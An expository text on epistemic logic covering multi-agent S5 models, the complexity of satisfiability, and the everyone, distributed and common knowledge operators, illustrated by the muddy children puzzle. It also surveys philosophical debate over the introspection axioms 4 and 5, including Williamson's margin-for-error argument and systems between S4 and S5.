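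Links between agents can still hold in a particular situation. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see every forehead except their own. Let p_2 mean that child 2 is muddy. Then p_2 → K_1 p_2 is true at every world of the model that Fagin and colleagues use for the puzzle. S5_n does not prove this formula, which is true only because the arrows in this model represent who can see whom.

With one agent, as we saw, we only need models in which every world has an arrow to every world. If we used such models for two agents, both would have the same arrows, so K_1 φ ↔ K_2 φ would be valid and they would always know the same things. With several agents, we can delete only the worlds that no path from the actual world reaches, where a path may combine different agents' arrows.

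### Nested knowledge

We saw that nested operators are unnecessary for a single agent. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues list four equivalences for removing them, written here without the agent's number:

- K K φ ↔ K φ
- K ¬K φ ↔ ¬K φ
- K(K φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (K φ ∨ K ψ)
- K(¬K φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (¬K φ ∨ K ψ)

All four hold because K φ has the same truth value throughout a cell. To remove nesting from a formula, we start with the innermost nested operators and repeat these steps:

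1. Take a subformula K χ where χ contains knowledge operators but no nested ones.
2. Treat each K θ inside χ as an atomic sentence, and rewrite χ as a conjunction of disjunctions.
3. Distribute the outer K over the conjunction.
4. Use the four equivalences to move every K θ and ¬K θ outside the outer K.

For example, K(p → K q) means that the agent knows that if p is true, she knows q. We can rewrite it as K(¬p ∨ K q), which is equivalent to K ¬p ∨ K q. So she either knows that p is false or knows q.

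With one agent and one atomic sentence p, every formula is equivalent to one of just 16. A formula's truth at a world depends only on whether p is true there and whether the world's cell also contains a world where p has the other truth value. This gives four cases, and there are 2^4 = 16 ways to choose the cases in which a formula is true.

With two agents there is no such limit, because K_2 φ can vary within one of agent 1's cells. Take a row of worlds w_0, w_1, …, w_n, each with loops for both agents. Agent 1 cannot tell w_0 from w_1, agent 2 cannot tell w_1 from w_2, agent 1 cannot tell w_2 from w_3, and so on. Let p be false only at w_n. At w_0, K_1 p depends on the worlds up to w_1, K_1 K_2 p on those up to w_2, and K_1 K_2 K_1 p on those up to w_3. The alternating formula with n operators is therefore false at w_0, and all the shorter ones are true.

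No formula with fewer than n nested operators is equivalent to that alternating formula. The truth value of a formula with fewer than n nested operators at w_0 depends only on worlds fewer than n steps away, so making p true at w_n would not change it. But the alternating formula would become true at w_0.

People who exchange emails build up such formulas one operator at a time. In the earlier example, Bob has read Ann's message m about dinner. If he replies and Ann reads the reply, then K_a K_b K_a m is true. But Bob does not know that she has read it, so K_b K_a K_b K_a m is false. Another email would add another operator, but its sender would not know whether the recipient had read it.

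### The cost of a second agent

A formula is satisfiable in S5 if it is true at some world of a model whose relations are equivalence relations. Since φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable, an algorithm that tests satisfiability also tests validity. The difficulty of the problem depends on the number of agents and on whether the language includes common knowledge:

| Language | Satisfiability in S5 |
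|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *Completeness and Complexity* credits the first result to Richard Ladner (1977) and the results for several agents to Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses (1992).

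For one agent, we saw that a satisfiable formula of length m is true in some model with at most m worlds. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess such a model in about m² steps and check it in about m³. Satisfiability is already NP-complete in propositional logic, so it remains NP-complete when we add one S5 agent.

These models are small because the worlds in a cell share witnesses. One world where ψ is false makes K_1 ψ false throughout its cell. With two agents, this witness may need a second witness for a false K_2 χ, the second may need a third for agent 1, and so on. Worlds in the same cell for agent 1 can be in different cells for agent 2, so they may all need separate witnesses. If each world needs two new witnesses at every alternation, d alternations require about 2^d worlds, and fairly short formulas can force this growth.

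The tree of witnesses may be very large, but its depth is limited by the nesting of operators in the formula. An algorithm can explore one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, because formulas about two agents can encode statements such as "for every truth value of p there is a truth value of q such that …". A model of such a formula has a branch for each value of p, and each branch has one value of q. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

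With common knowledge, one formula can constrain worlds at any distance, so a short formula can force a path through exponentially many different worlds. Exponential time is still enough, because an algorithm can list all the candidate worlds, which are sets of subformulas, and repeatedly delete those that lack a witness. Since P and EXPTIME are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for S5 with common knowledge.

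If NP and PSPACE differ, S5 and KD45 are the only logics compared in *Completeness and Complexity* whose satisfiability problem becomes harder with a second agent. For K, T and S4, the problem is already PSPACE-complete with one agent.

Checking a formula in a given finite model is much easier. If the formula has no group operators, this takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, however many agents there are. But the model may be large. For example, the model for the puzzle with n muddy children has 2^n worlds.

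### Three operators for groups

Three operators describe the knowledge of a group:

- E φ means that everyone in the group knows φ.
- D φ means that φ is distributed knowledge, so the members' combined information implies it. If Alice knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan.
- C φ means that φ is common knowledge, so E φ, E E φ and so on are all true.

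The philosopher David Lewis first studied common knowledge to explain conventions. For example, drivers who know that red means "stop" cannot feel safe unless they also know that other drivers know it.

Each operator has the same truth clause as K_i but uses a different relation:

| Operator | There is an arrow from s to t when | Worlds accessible from (A,B) in the card game |
|---|---|---|
| E | at least one member has an arrow from s to t | (A,B), (A,C), (C,B) |
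| D | every member has an arrow from s to t | (A,B) |
| C | a path of one or more members' arrows leads from s to t | all six |

The relation for E is the union of the members' relations, the one for D is their intersection, and the one for C is the transitive closure of their union. At (A,B), the players have distributed knowledge of the whole deal, 1A ∧ 2B. They have common knowledge only of what is true at all six worlds, such as 1B → (2A ∨ 2C).

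With fewer arrows, there are fewer worlds where φ must hold, so C φ implies E φ, E φ implies K_i φ for every member i, and K_i φ implies D φ. None of the converses is valid for a group of two or more agents.

Axiom K and necessitation hold for all three operators because their proofs work for any relation. To prove T, 4 and 5 for an operator, it is enough to show that its relation is an equivalence relation whenever the members' relations are.

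The relation for distributed knowledge is the intersection of the members' relations. It is reflexive because every member has a loop at every world. It is symmetric because if every member has an arrow from s to t, then every member has one from t to s. It is transitive because if every member has arrows from s to t and from t to u, then every member has one from s to u.

The relation for common knowledge is reflexive because each member's relation has a loop at every state. If a path leads from s to t, we can reverse each of its arrows to get a path from t to s, so the relation is symmetric. If another path leads from t to u, the two together form a path from s to u, so the relation is transitive.

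T, 4 and 5 therefore hold for both D and C. The relation for C is transitive whatever the members' relations are, so C φ → C C φ is valid even if the members lack positive introspection.

A group's distributed belief can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose Fred considers possible only a world where his son is drug-free, while his wife considers possible only one where the son is not. Each has consistent beliefs, but no world is accessible to both, so they have distributed belief in every formula, including contradictions.

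### Why "everyone knows" lacks introspection

The union of two equivalence relations is always reflexive and symmetric, so T and B hold for E. But it need not be transitive, as the earlier three-world model shows. In that model, which is the San Francisco weather model with the worlds renamed, agent b cannot tell s from t, agent a cannot tell t from u, and p is false only at u.

| World | K_a p | K_b p | E p | E E p | D p | C p |
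|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | true | true | false | true | false |
| t | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| u | false | false | false | false | false | false |

As we saw, both agents know p at s, but b does not know that a knows it. So E p is true at s but E E p is false, and axiom 4 fails for E. Axiom 5 fails at t. E p is false there, but b's arrow leads from t to s, where E p is true, so E ¬E p is false at t.

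The union has arrows in both directions between s and t and between t and u, but none between s and u. The observer who judges a tree's height by eye has the same relation, so "everyone knows" behaves like that observer's knowledge, even though each agent has perfect introspection.

In a finite group, E φ is short for a conjunction of formulas K_i φ, so E adds no expressive power. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state that replacing E by individual operators can make formulas exponentially longer, even in S5. Their example repeats E n times for two agents, but it does not show this for S5, where consecutive operators for the same agent collapse into one. In S5, E repeated n times before φ is therefore equivalent to the conjunction of two formulas, K_a K_b K_a … φ and K_b K_a K_b … φ, each with n alternating operators.

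### Common knowledge and the muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows the difference between common knowledge and what everyone knows. Suppose there are three children, and children 1 and 3 have muddy foreheads. We write this world as (1,0,1), where 1 means muddy and 0 means clean. A child cannot distinguish between two worlds that differ only in that child's own forehead.

Let p mean that at least one child is muddy. Everyone knows p at (1,0,1), because each child can see a muddy forehead. But child 1 cannot rule out (0,0,1), and at that world child 3 cannot rule out (0,0,0), where p is false. So E E p, "everyone knows that everyone knows that p", is false at (1,0,1). In general, with k muddy children, the statement formed by putting "everyone knows that" before p k − 1 times is true, but adding it once more makes the statement false.

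Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. The children learn nothing new about the foreheads, but the announcement makes p common knowledge by ruling out (0,0,0) for everyone. He then asks each child whether they know if they are muddy, and they all answer "No" at the same time. A lone muddy child would have seen no mud and answered "Yes", so their answers rule out the worlds with one muddy child. When he asks again, children 1 and 3 both answer "Yes", because each sees only one muddy child and now knows that there are at least two.

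Without the announcement, the father could repeat his question forever and learn nothing. At every world, each child considers both being clean and being muddy possible, so every child would answer "No" at every world, and the answers would rule out no worlds.

### Two further principles for common knowledge

The S5 axioms for C do not connect common knowledge with the knowledge of individuals. Two further principles do:

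- the fixed-point axiom, C φ → E(φ ∧ C φ);
- the induction rule: from φ → E(ψ ∧ φ), infer φ → C ψ.

The axiom means that if φ is common knowledge, everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. To prove it, suppose φ is true at every world reachable from s by a path, and let t be any world one step from s. Then φ is true at t. Every world reachable from t is also reachable from s, so C φ is true at t too.

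To prove the induction rule, suppose φ → E(ψ ∧ φ) is true throughout a model and φ is true at s. Then φ and ψ are true at every world one step from s. Since φ is true at those worlds, both are also true at every world two steps from s, and so on along every path. So C ψ is true at s. In the puzzle, φ could be "the father has made his announcement in front of everyone" and ψ "at least one child is muddy". Whenever φ is true, everyone knows both φ and ψ, so ψ is common knowledge.

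Both the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule are needed to characterize common knowledge. The axiom makes C φ imply every repetition of E applied to φ, and the rule prevents C φ from requiring anything more. If we read C φ as "φ is true at every world of the model", the S5 axioms and the fixed-point axiom still hold, but the induction rule fails in a model with two unconnected parts when φ and ψ are both true throughout one part and false throughout the other. If we read C as E instead, the induction rule holds, but the fixed-point axiom fails at s in the three-world model.

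With the axioms for individual agents, these principles also prove the S5 axioms for C. For positive introspection, the fixed-point axiom gives C φ → E C φ, and the induction rule, with C φ in place of both φ and ψ, gives C φ → C C φ. Negative introspection takes five steps:

1. ¬C φ → ¬K_i C φ (axiom T)
2. ¬K_i C φ → K_i ¬K_i C φ (axiom 5)
3. K_i ¬K_i C φ → K_i ¬C φ (from C φ → K_i C φ, by necessitation and axiom K)
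4. ¬C φ → E ¬C φ (lines 1 to 3 for every member)
5. ¬C φ → C ¬C φ (induction rule)

*Completeness and Complexity* proves that adding these two principles and the definition of E to S5_n gives a complete system. This is somewhat surprising, since C φ stands for an infinite conjunction. No formula that uses only the individual operators can replace it, because the truth of a formula with d nested operators depends only on worlds at most d steps away, while the truth of C p depends on worlds at every distance.

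For the same reason, the completeness proof uses a finite model, built from a finite set of formulas, instead of the full canonical model. The infinite set that contains ¬C p, E p, E E p and so on is consistent, because any finite number of its formulas are true together at the start of a long enough row of worlds. But they cannot all be true at one world, so the truth lemma fails in the canonical model at any maximal consistent set that contains them.

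### What pooling information means

Distributed knowledge also needs principles that connect it with individual knowledge. The distributed knowledge of a single agent is that agent's knowledge, and a larger group has all the distributed knowledge of any smaller group within it. S5_n together with these two principles and the S5 axioms for D is a complete system. Adding D does not change the complexity of satisfiability.

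Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that distributed knowledge is not quite what the members of a group would know if they talked to one another, though it is often explained that way. Consider four worlds at the corners of a square, with p true at two opposite corners and false at the other two. Agent a cannot tell the two top worlds apart, or the two bottom worlds, and agent b cannot tell the two left worlds apart, or the two right worlds. At a corner where p is true, each agent considers one other world possible, and p is false there. These two worlds are different, so together the agents can rule out both, and D p is true.

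A second model has only two worlds, p is true in one and false in the other, and neither agent can tell them apart. Here D p is false. Yet this model and the square are bisimilar, so exactly the same formulas without D are true at matching worlds. In each model, the two agents know the same D-free formulas as each other. In the square, they have distributed knowledge of p even though neither can state a fact, in a formula without D, that the other does not already know.

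D φ therefore depends on which worlds the agents can rule out together, and they may be able to rule out more than they can express in the language. Some researchers avoid this mismatch by interpreting D only in models where no two worlds are bisimilar, which excludes the square.

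## Whether an agent's accessibility relation is an equivalence relation

In Kripke models of knowledge, we can argue about the S5 axioms directly or about the accessibility relation. The argument for an equivalence relation starts from the idea that an agent cannot tell two worlds apart when it has the same information in both. Almost everyone accepts reflexivity, because knowledge implies truth, but there are separate objections to transitivity and symmetry.

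### Having the same information

Suppose that agent i has some information f_i(s) at each world s, such as the card she is holding. Let t be accessible from s exactly when f_i(s) = f_i(t). Then R_i is an equivalence relation because identity is:

- f_i(s) = f_i(s), so R_i is reflexive.
- If f_i(s) = f_i(t), then f_i(t) = f_i(s), so R_i is symmetric.
- If f_i(s) = f_i(t) and f_i(t) = f_i(u), then f_i(s) = f_i(u), so R_i is transitive.

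Conversely, we can describe any equivalence relation in this way by letting f_i(s) be the cell that contains s.

*Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Pacuit, 2012) gives examples of such information. In poker, it is the hand a player was dealt. In a distributed computer system, it is a processor's local state, meaning the values of the variables the processor can access. For the philosopher David Lewis, it is a person's experiences and memories.

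Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example with two processors, a and b, and three variables, x, y and z, each equal to 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and processor b can read y and z. There are eight states, and 010 is the one where x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0.

| Processor | Reads | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| a | x and y | {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101}, {110, 111} |
| b | y and z | {000, 100}, {001, 101}, {010, 110}, {011, 111} |

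At 010, a knows that x = 0 and y = 1. It does not know that z = 0, because z = 1 at 011. It does know that b knows the value of z, since b reads z in both states.

Both introspection axioms hold because a reads the same values at 010 and 011, and so knows the same formulas at both states. If a knows φ at either state, it therefore knows that it knows φ, and if it does not know φ, it knows that it does not.

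### Knowledge as a union of cells

Economists usually present the same idea in Robert Aumann's (1976) partition framework, which starts from the cells and works with events (sets of worlds) instead of formulas. Agent i knows an event E at world s when the cell containing s lies entirely inside E. So K_i(E), the event that agent i knows E, is the union of the cells inside E.

For example, let E be the event that at least two of the three variables equal 1, which is {011, 101, 110, 111}. Only one of a's cells, {110, 111}, is contained in E, so K_a(E) = {110, 111}. At 101, E is true but a does not know it, because a cannot rule out 100.

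If U is a union of cells, then K_i(U) = U, because the cells inside U are the ones that make it up. The introspection axioms follow immediately:

- K_i(E) is a union of cells, so K_i(K_i(E)) = K_i(E). This gives axiom 4.
- The worlds outside K_i(E) make up the remaining cells, so the complement of K_i(E) is also a union of cells. The agent therefore knows this complement at every world in it, which gives axiom 5.

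In the example, the complement of K_a(E) contains six states, which form three of a's cells. At each of these states, a knows that it does not know E.

T holds because every world belongs to its own cell, so if the cell is inside E, the world is too. Distribution holds because a cell lies inside both E and F exactly when it lies inside their intersection. Necessitation holds because every cell lies inside the set of all worlds.

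These proofs are correct, but they assume that one state is accessible from another when the agent has the same information in both. Pacuit also describes a more neutral reading, on which t is accessible from s when everything the agent knows at s is true at t. This makes the relation reflexive, since whatever she knows at s is true at s, but it does not guarantee symmetry or transitivity. The objections below mostly use this second reading.

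### Inexact knowledge and transitivity

The table extends the earlier example of the observer who can judge a tree's height only to within one meter. It covers more heights, in whole meters, and shows what she knows about the claim that the tree is at most 12 meters tall.

| Actual height | Heights she cannot rule out | Knows "at most 12" | Knows that she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | Yes | Yes |
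| 11 | 10, 11, 12 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 11, 12, 13 | No | No |
| 13 | 12, 13, 14 | No | No |

Suppose a tree is 11 meters tall, and an observer can rule out only heights that differ from the true one by more than a meter. She knows that the tree is at most 12 meters tall. But she doesn't know that she knows this, because she can't rule out that the tree is 12 meters tall, and if it were, she couldn't rule out 13. Axiom 4 therefore fails. She does know that she knows the tree is at most 13 meters tall, and each further "she knows that" raises the bound by another meter.

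This model shows how 4 could fail, but not that it fails for real knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that it does. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* restates his argument with a clock that has an unmarked face. It is 12:17, and Ann can read the minute hand only to within one minute. Let p_j mean that the hand points to minute j. The argument assumes that Ann knows her margin of error, so she knows that if p_{j+1} is true, she cannot rule out p_j. Equivalently, she knows that if she knows p_j is false, then p_{j+1} is false too.

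1. K_i ¬p_0 (Ann can see that it is not 12:00)
2. K_i K_i ¬p_0 (axiom 4)
3. K_i(K_i ¬p_0 → ¬p_1) (she knows her margin of error)
4. K_i ¬p_1 (axiom K, lines 2 and 3)

Repeating lines 2 to 4 gives K_i ¬p_2, K_i ¬p_3 and eventually K_i ¬p_17. T then implies that the hand does not point to 17, which is false. Williamson concludes that 4 is false. Without 4, the other assumptions are consistent, because they all hold in a model like that of the tree, with minutes in place of meters. Since T and 5 imply 4, this is also an argument against 5.

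The assumption about the margin of error rests on the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. *Logic 2* motivates this with the example of a person looking at the only real barn in a valley full of fake ones. The person's belief that it is a barn is true and reasonable, but they seem not to know it, because they could easily have been looking at a fake.

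Safety requires a belief to be true in all sufficiently similar cases. Knowing that one knows requires the belief to be safe in those cases too, so it must also be true in the cases similar to them. But similarity is not transitive, since many small differences can add up to a large one.

Williamson applies the same reasoning to other states of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes his example of someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. Suppose that whenever people feel cold, they know it. By safety, if they know it at one moment, they must still feel cold a millisecond later. These two claims imply that the person still feels cold at noon. Williamson rejects the first claim and concludes that people are not always in a position to know that they feel cold. People can also gain or lose knowledge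 gradually, so he argues that they are not always in a position to know that they know something.

The surprise examination paradox is another reason to doubt 4. A teacher announces an exam that the pupils will not be able to predict the day before. The pupils reason that it cannot be on the last day, because they would then be able to predict it. They then rule out the day before that, and so on through the whole term. To rule out the second-to-last day, they must know that their reasoning about the last day works. To rule out the day before that, they must know that they know this. Each earlier day requires another layer of knowledge, much as the tree's observer loses another meter with each layer. If the pupils cannot keep adding layers, their argument may rule out the last day or two but not the whole term.

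### Hintikka's defense of positive introspection

Jaakko Hintikka accepted axiom 4 for a demanding concept of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if no further inquiry could give the agent a reason to stop believing p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an agent's evidence for p leaves open that she does not know p.
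2. Then further inquiry could in principle show her that she does not know p.
3. This would give her a reason to stop believing p, because people should not believe what they do not know.
4. So her evidence is not conclusive.

Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out that she does not know p, so she can know that she knows it. The third line is open to doubt, because people can reasonably believe that a train will be on time without knowing it, and learning that they do not know it need not change their minds.

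Hintikka did not claim that 4 holds for the ordinary concept of knowledge. Some objections to the axiom, such as that animals and young children know things but lack the concept of knowledge, are therefore irrelevant to his argument. He and Williamson may also both be right, since looking at a distant tree gives ordinary knowledge but rarely evidence that no further inquiry could undermine. Hintikka also saw drawbacks in the demanding concept, which requires such evidence. Its standards seem unrealistically high, and a claim to have conclusive evidence can discourage further inquiry.

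Whether philosophers accept axiom 4 often depends on what they think separates knowledge from true belief. Internalists hold that people can identify this extra ingredient through introspection and reflection alone, so it is natural for them to accept something like 4. Externalists hold that this ingredient may be a fact about the outside world, such as the reliability of the person's eyesight. It is natural for them to reject 4, because people with reliable eyesight may have no idea that it is reliable.

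But externalists can also accept 4, as an account of knowledge described in *Logic 2* shows. On this account, an agent knows p when two conditions are met:

- under normal conditions, anyone in her belief state would be right about p;
- conditions are in fact normal.

Suppose she knows p in this sense. The first condition is a claim about all worlds, so if it is true at one world, it is true at all of them. Both conditions then hold at any normal world where she is in the same belief state, so she knows p there. This means her belief state guarantees, under normal conditions, that she knows p. Since conditions are in fact normal, she knows that she knows p. Axiom 5 fails on this account because she knows nothing when conditions are not normal. In that case she does not know p, and she does not know that she does not know it.

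### Replies to Williamson

One reply is that knowledge need not be safe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, which she almost did, she would have put an undetectable poison in the water. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong. This is a problem for safety as a general rule, but *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* points out that safety may still be a reasonable requirement for inexact observations, which is all the clock argument needs.

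Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the margin-for-error principle fails even for some inexact knowledge, namely where the quantity being judged has the same value in all similar cases. If the tree could not easily have been a meter taller, there is no similar case in which its extra height makes the observer's belief false, so safety gives no reason to require a margin.

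Another group of replies distinguishes kinds or stages of knowledge. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson's derivation wrongly treats distinct kinds of knowledge as the same. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* separates what Ann knows before she looks at the clock from what she knows afterwards. Suppose an oracle that always tells the truth informs her that it is not between 12:00 and 12:16. She then knows that the hand does not point to 16, although it points to 17. Her margin of error therefore applies to what she learns by looking, not to everything she knows.

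With the margin limited in this way, line 3 is only the claim that if Ann can see that the hand does not point to 0, then it does not point to 1. To use this line, she must know that she can see that the hand does not point to 0. Axiom 4 implies that she knows that she knows this, but not that she knows she can see it, so the derivation stops.

This reply preserves axiom 4, but Ann still lacks another kind of self-knowledge. If she always knew exactly which minutes she could rule out by sight, she could use her known margin to work out the exact time. At 12:17 she can see that the hand does not point to 15. She could not see this if it pointed to 16, so she could rule out 16, and 18 in the same way. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* concludes that inexact observation conflicts with dynamic introspection rather than with axiom 4. Dynamic introspection is the principle that if an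 observation will give agents knowledge of p, they know beforehand that it will.

The debate over axiom 4 is still open. In *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, Ramachandran (2012) rejects three arguments against 4 that draw on Williamson's book, and finds reasons to accept the axiom in the most favorable circumstances. The derivation also uses axiom K once for each minute, so rejecting K would block it, but we would then have to give up Kripke models too.

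### Learning more and symmetry

Hintikka accepted axioms T and 4 but rejected 5. Given T and 4, axiom 5 holds exactly when the accessibility relation is symmetric, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument against symmetry. Suppose an agent has some information at s and has learned something more at t. Then t is accessible from s, because she knows at least as much at t as she does at s, but s is not accessible from t, because she knows less at s.

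Hintikka's alternatives are partial descriptions of worlds. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* explains, they need only be large enough to show that the situation described is possible. We can think of each arrow as leading to a situation in which the agent still knows everything she knows now, and may know more. So if she knows something, she knows that she knows it, which is axiom 4.

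If K_i ¬K_i φ means that the agent will still not know φ however much she learns, then axiom 5 implies that people can never discover anything they do not already know. This is clearly false, because an agent may later learn what she did not know.

The argument is less convincing if K_i describes what an agent knows at a particular time. At noon, a card player may know that she does not know her opponent's card. She can rule out every world where she knows the card at noon, so axiom 5 can hold for her knowledge at noon even if she is about to see the card.

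### Mistakes and unawareness

Another objection to axiom 5 also applies to knowledge at a single time. Carla is certain that her phone is at home and believes that she knows it, but someone has stolen it. Since the phone is not at home, she does not know that it is. If she knew that she did not know it, she would also believe that she did not know it, contradicting her belief that she does. So if her beliefs are consistent, she does not know that she does not know, and axiom 5 fails. Stalnaker's *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* also discusses agents who mistakenly think they know something.

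In ordinary English, "Carla doesn't know that her phone is at home" suggests that the phone is at home, but the formula ¬K_i p does not imply p. If ¬K_i p did imply p, then ¬p would imply K_i p, and everyone would know every falsehood. The objection to axiom 5 depends only on the weaker reading, on which people do not know p if p is false.

*Logic 2* gives an example about skepticism that also challenges symmetry. In another world, we are brains in vats with exactly the same experiences as in the actual world. The vat world is not accessible from the actual world, because we know here that we have hands. But the brains know very little, so the actual world is compatible with everything they know and is accessible from the vat world.

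A symmetric relation has arrows in both directions between the actual world and the vat world, or in neither. If it has both arrows, nobody in the actual world knows that they have hands. If it has neither, the brains in vats can rule out the actual world, although it would seem the same to them as their own. If information consists of experiences, people have the same information in both worlds, so the relation has both arrows and nobody in the actual world knows that they have hands. Avoiding both consequences requires giving up symmetry or leaving the vat world out of the model.

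People may also fail to know that they do not know something because they have never thought about it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a reader who had never heard of Moore's paradox before opening their book. She probably did not know that she did not know what it was, since the question had never occurred to her. The awareness models described earlier represent such agents. Standard S5 models instead assume that agents have a complete overview of the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this assumption natural for the hyper-rational agents of game theory and computer science.

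Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a similar example against axiom 4. A pupil who cannot answer a question may be able to work out the answer after asking a few more questions. The pupil seems to have already known the answer without knowing that they knew it.

### How belief can collapse into knowledge

The example of Carla's phone shows that axiom 5 conflicts with plausible claims about belief. Frans Voorbraak showed in 1993 that mistakes like Carla's are impossible if axiom 5 holds for knowledge, an agent's beliefs are consistent, and knowledge implies belief.

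1. ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ (axiom 5)
2. K_i ¬K_i φ → B_i ¬K_i φ (knowledge implies belief)
3. B_i ¬K_i φ → ¬B_i K_i φ (consistent belief)
4. ¬K_i φ → ¬B_i K_i φ (propositional logic, lines 1 to 3)
5. B_i K_i φ → K_i φ (contrapositive of line 4)

So anyone who believes that she knows something does know it. By T, what she knows is true, so nobody can believe that she knows something that is in fact false.

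The result is even stronger if we add the principle B_i φ → B_i K_i φ, which means people believe they know whatever they believe. This is plausible if belief means certainty. Combined with line 5, it gives B_i φ → K_i φ. Since knowledge implies belief, the two are then equivalent. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986. Pacuit presents it as a contradiction for anyone who is certain of something false. By 5 and the other principles, such a person must believe both that she knows it and that she does not.

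Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that the collapse requires all four principles. We can check this using models with two worlds, s and t, where p is true only at t. In each row of the table, one principle fails and the other three hold.

| Principle that fails | Arrows for knowledge | Arrows for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 5 | A loop at each world, and s to t | s to t, t to t |
| Belief is consistent | A loop at each world | None |
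| Knowledge implies belief | A loop at each world | s to t, t to t |
| Believing implies believing that one knows | All four possible arrows | s to t, t to t |

In every row, the agent believes p at s but does not know it, because p is false there. So giving up any one of the four principles is enough to prevent the collapse.

*Logic 2* treats the collapse as another reason to reject axiom 5. Joseph Halpern proposed in 1996 that knowledge should imply belief only for formulas without knowledge or belief operators. This restriction blocks line 2 of the derivation, which applies the principle to ¬K_i φ.

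A third option is to keep 5 and weaken the concept of belief. Pacuit's models rank the worlds in each cell by plausibility. Agents know what is true throughout their cell and believe what is true at its most plausible worlds. In one of his examples, Ann and Bob have not yet looked at two coins in separate drawers. Both coins are tails up, but Ann and Bob each believe that both are heads up. Neither knows that the coins are heads up, and each knows that they lack this knowledge. People who believe something in this sense consider it most plausible, so they need not believe that they know it. Carla, who is certain, does not fit this model.

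### Knowledge as available information

One reply to the objections to S5 is that they concern a different concept of knowledge. Pacuit suggests that in many situations it is more natural to read K_i φ as "agent i is informed that φ is true". As with the implicit knowledge discussed earlier, people may not have noticed everything they know in this sense, so such knowledge need not imply belief. Carla is certain that the phone is not gone, but her information may leave open that it is. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider S5 a useful idealization in distributed computing and economics, where this reading often fits well.

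We can treat the tree's observer in the same way. Suppose each world specifies both the tree's height and how tall it looks to her, and that the two never differ by more than one meter. Her information is how tall the tree looks. If it looks 11 meters tall, she can rule out every height except 10, 11 and 12, whichever is the true height. She knows that the tree is at most 12 meters tall, and she knows that she knows this. The relation is an equivalence relation because it links worlds in which the tree looks equally tall, so axiom 4 holds.

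This model violates Williamson's margin for error principle. When the tree is 12 meters tall but looks 11, the observer knows that it is at most 12 meters tall, even though this would be false if the tree were any taller. The model also assumes that her eyes are never wrong by more than one meter. If we add a world where the tree is 13 meters tall but looks 11, the relation is still an equivalence relation, but she no longer knows "at most 12" at any world where the tree looks 11.

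At 010, processor a knows that y = 1 because the model contains no state where it misreads y. If we add a state where y = 0 but a reads 1 because of a fault, a no longer knows that y = 1 at 010, even though no fault occurs there. S5 still holds, but what the processor knows depends on which faults the modeler includes. Pacuit therefore describes these models as precise accounts of what the modeler takes the agents to know.

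### Systems between S4 and S5

Those who accept 4 but not 5 can use S4 or one of several systems between S4 and S5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, S4 is probably the closest standard system to Hintikka's view. Franz von Kutschera argued for S4.4 in 1976, Wolfgang Lenzen suggested S4.2 in 1978, and van der Hoek argued for S4.3 in 1993. All these systems contain K, T and 4, so their relations are reflexive and transitive. The table gives the axiom each one adds and the further condition that axiom places on the relation.

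| System | Added axiom | If s R_i t and s R_i u, then | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | None | No further condition | Hintikka |
| S4.2 | M_i K_i φ → K_i M_i φ | t R_i v and u R_i v for some v | Lenzen |
| S4.3 | (M_i φ ∧ M_i ψ) → (M_i(φ ∧ M_i ψ) ∨ M_i(ψ ∧ M_i φ)) | t R_i u or u R_i t | van der Hoek |
| S4.4 | (φ ∧ M_i K_i φ) → K_i φ | t R_i u or s = u | von Kutschera |
| S5 | M_i K_i φ → K_i φ | t R_i u | Fagin and colleagues |

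The S4.3 axiom usually has a third disjunct, M_i(φ ∧ ψ), which T makes redundant here. The S5 axiom is the contrapositive of 5.

Each condition in the table implies the one above it, so the systems become stronger from top to bottom. For example, the S4.4 condition gives either t R_i u or s = u. If s = u, then s R_i t becomes u R_i t, so the S4.3 condition holds in both cases. To get from S4.3 to S4.2, let v be u if t R_i u, and t otherwise. By reflexivity, both t and u then have an arrow to v.

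*Logic 2* gives an argument for the S4.2 axiom from the principles that beliefs are consistent, that knowledge implies belief, and that people believe they know whatever they believe. It replaces 5 with the weaker principle ¬B_i φ → K_i ¬B_i φ, which says that people know when they lack a belief. Together, these principles imply that an agent believes φ exactly when she cannot rule out that she knows φ.

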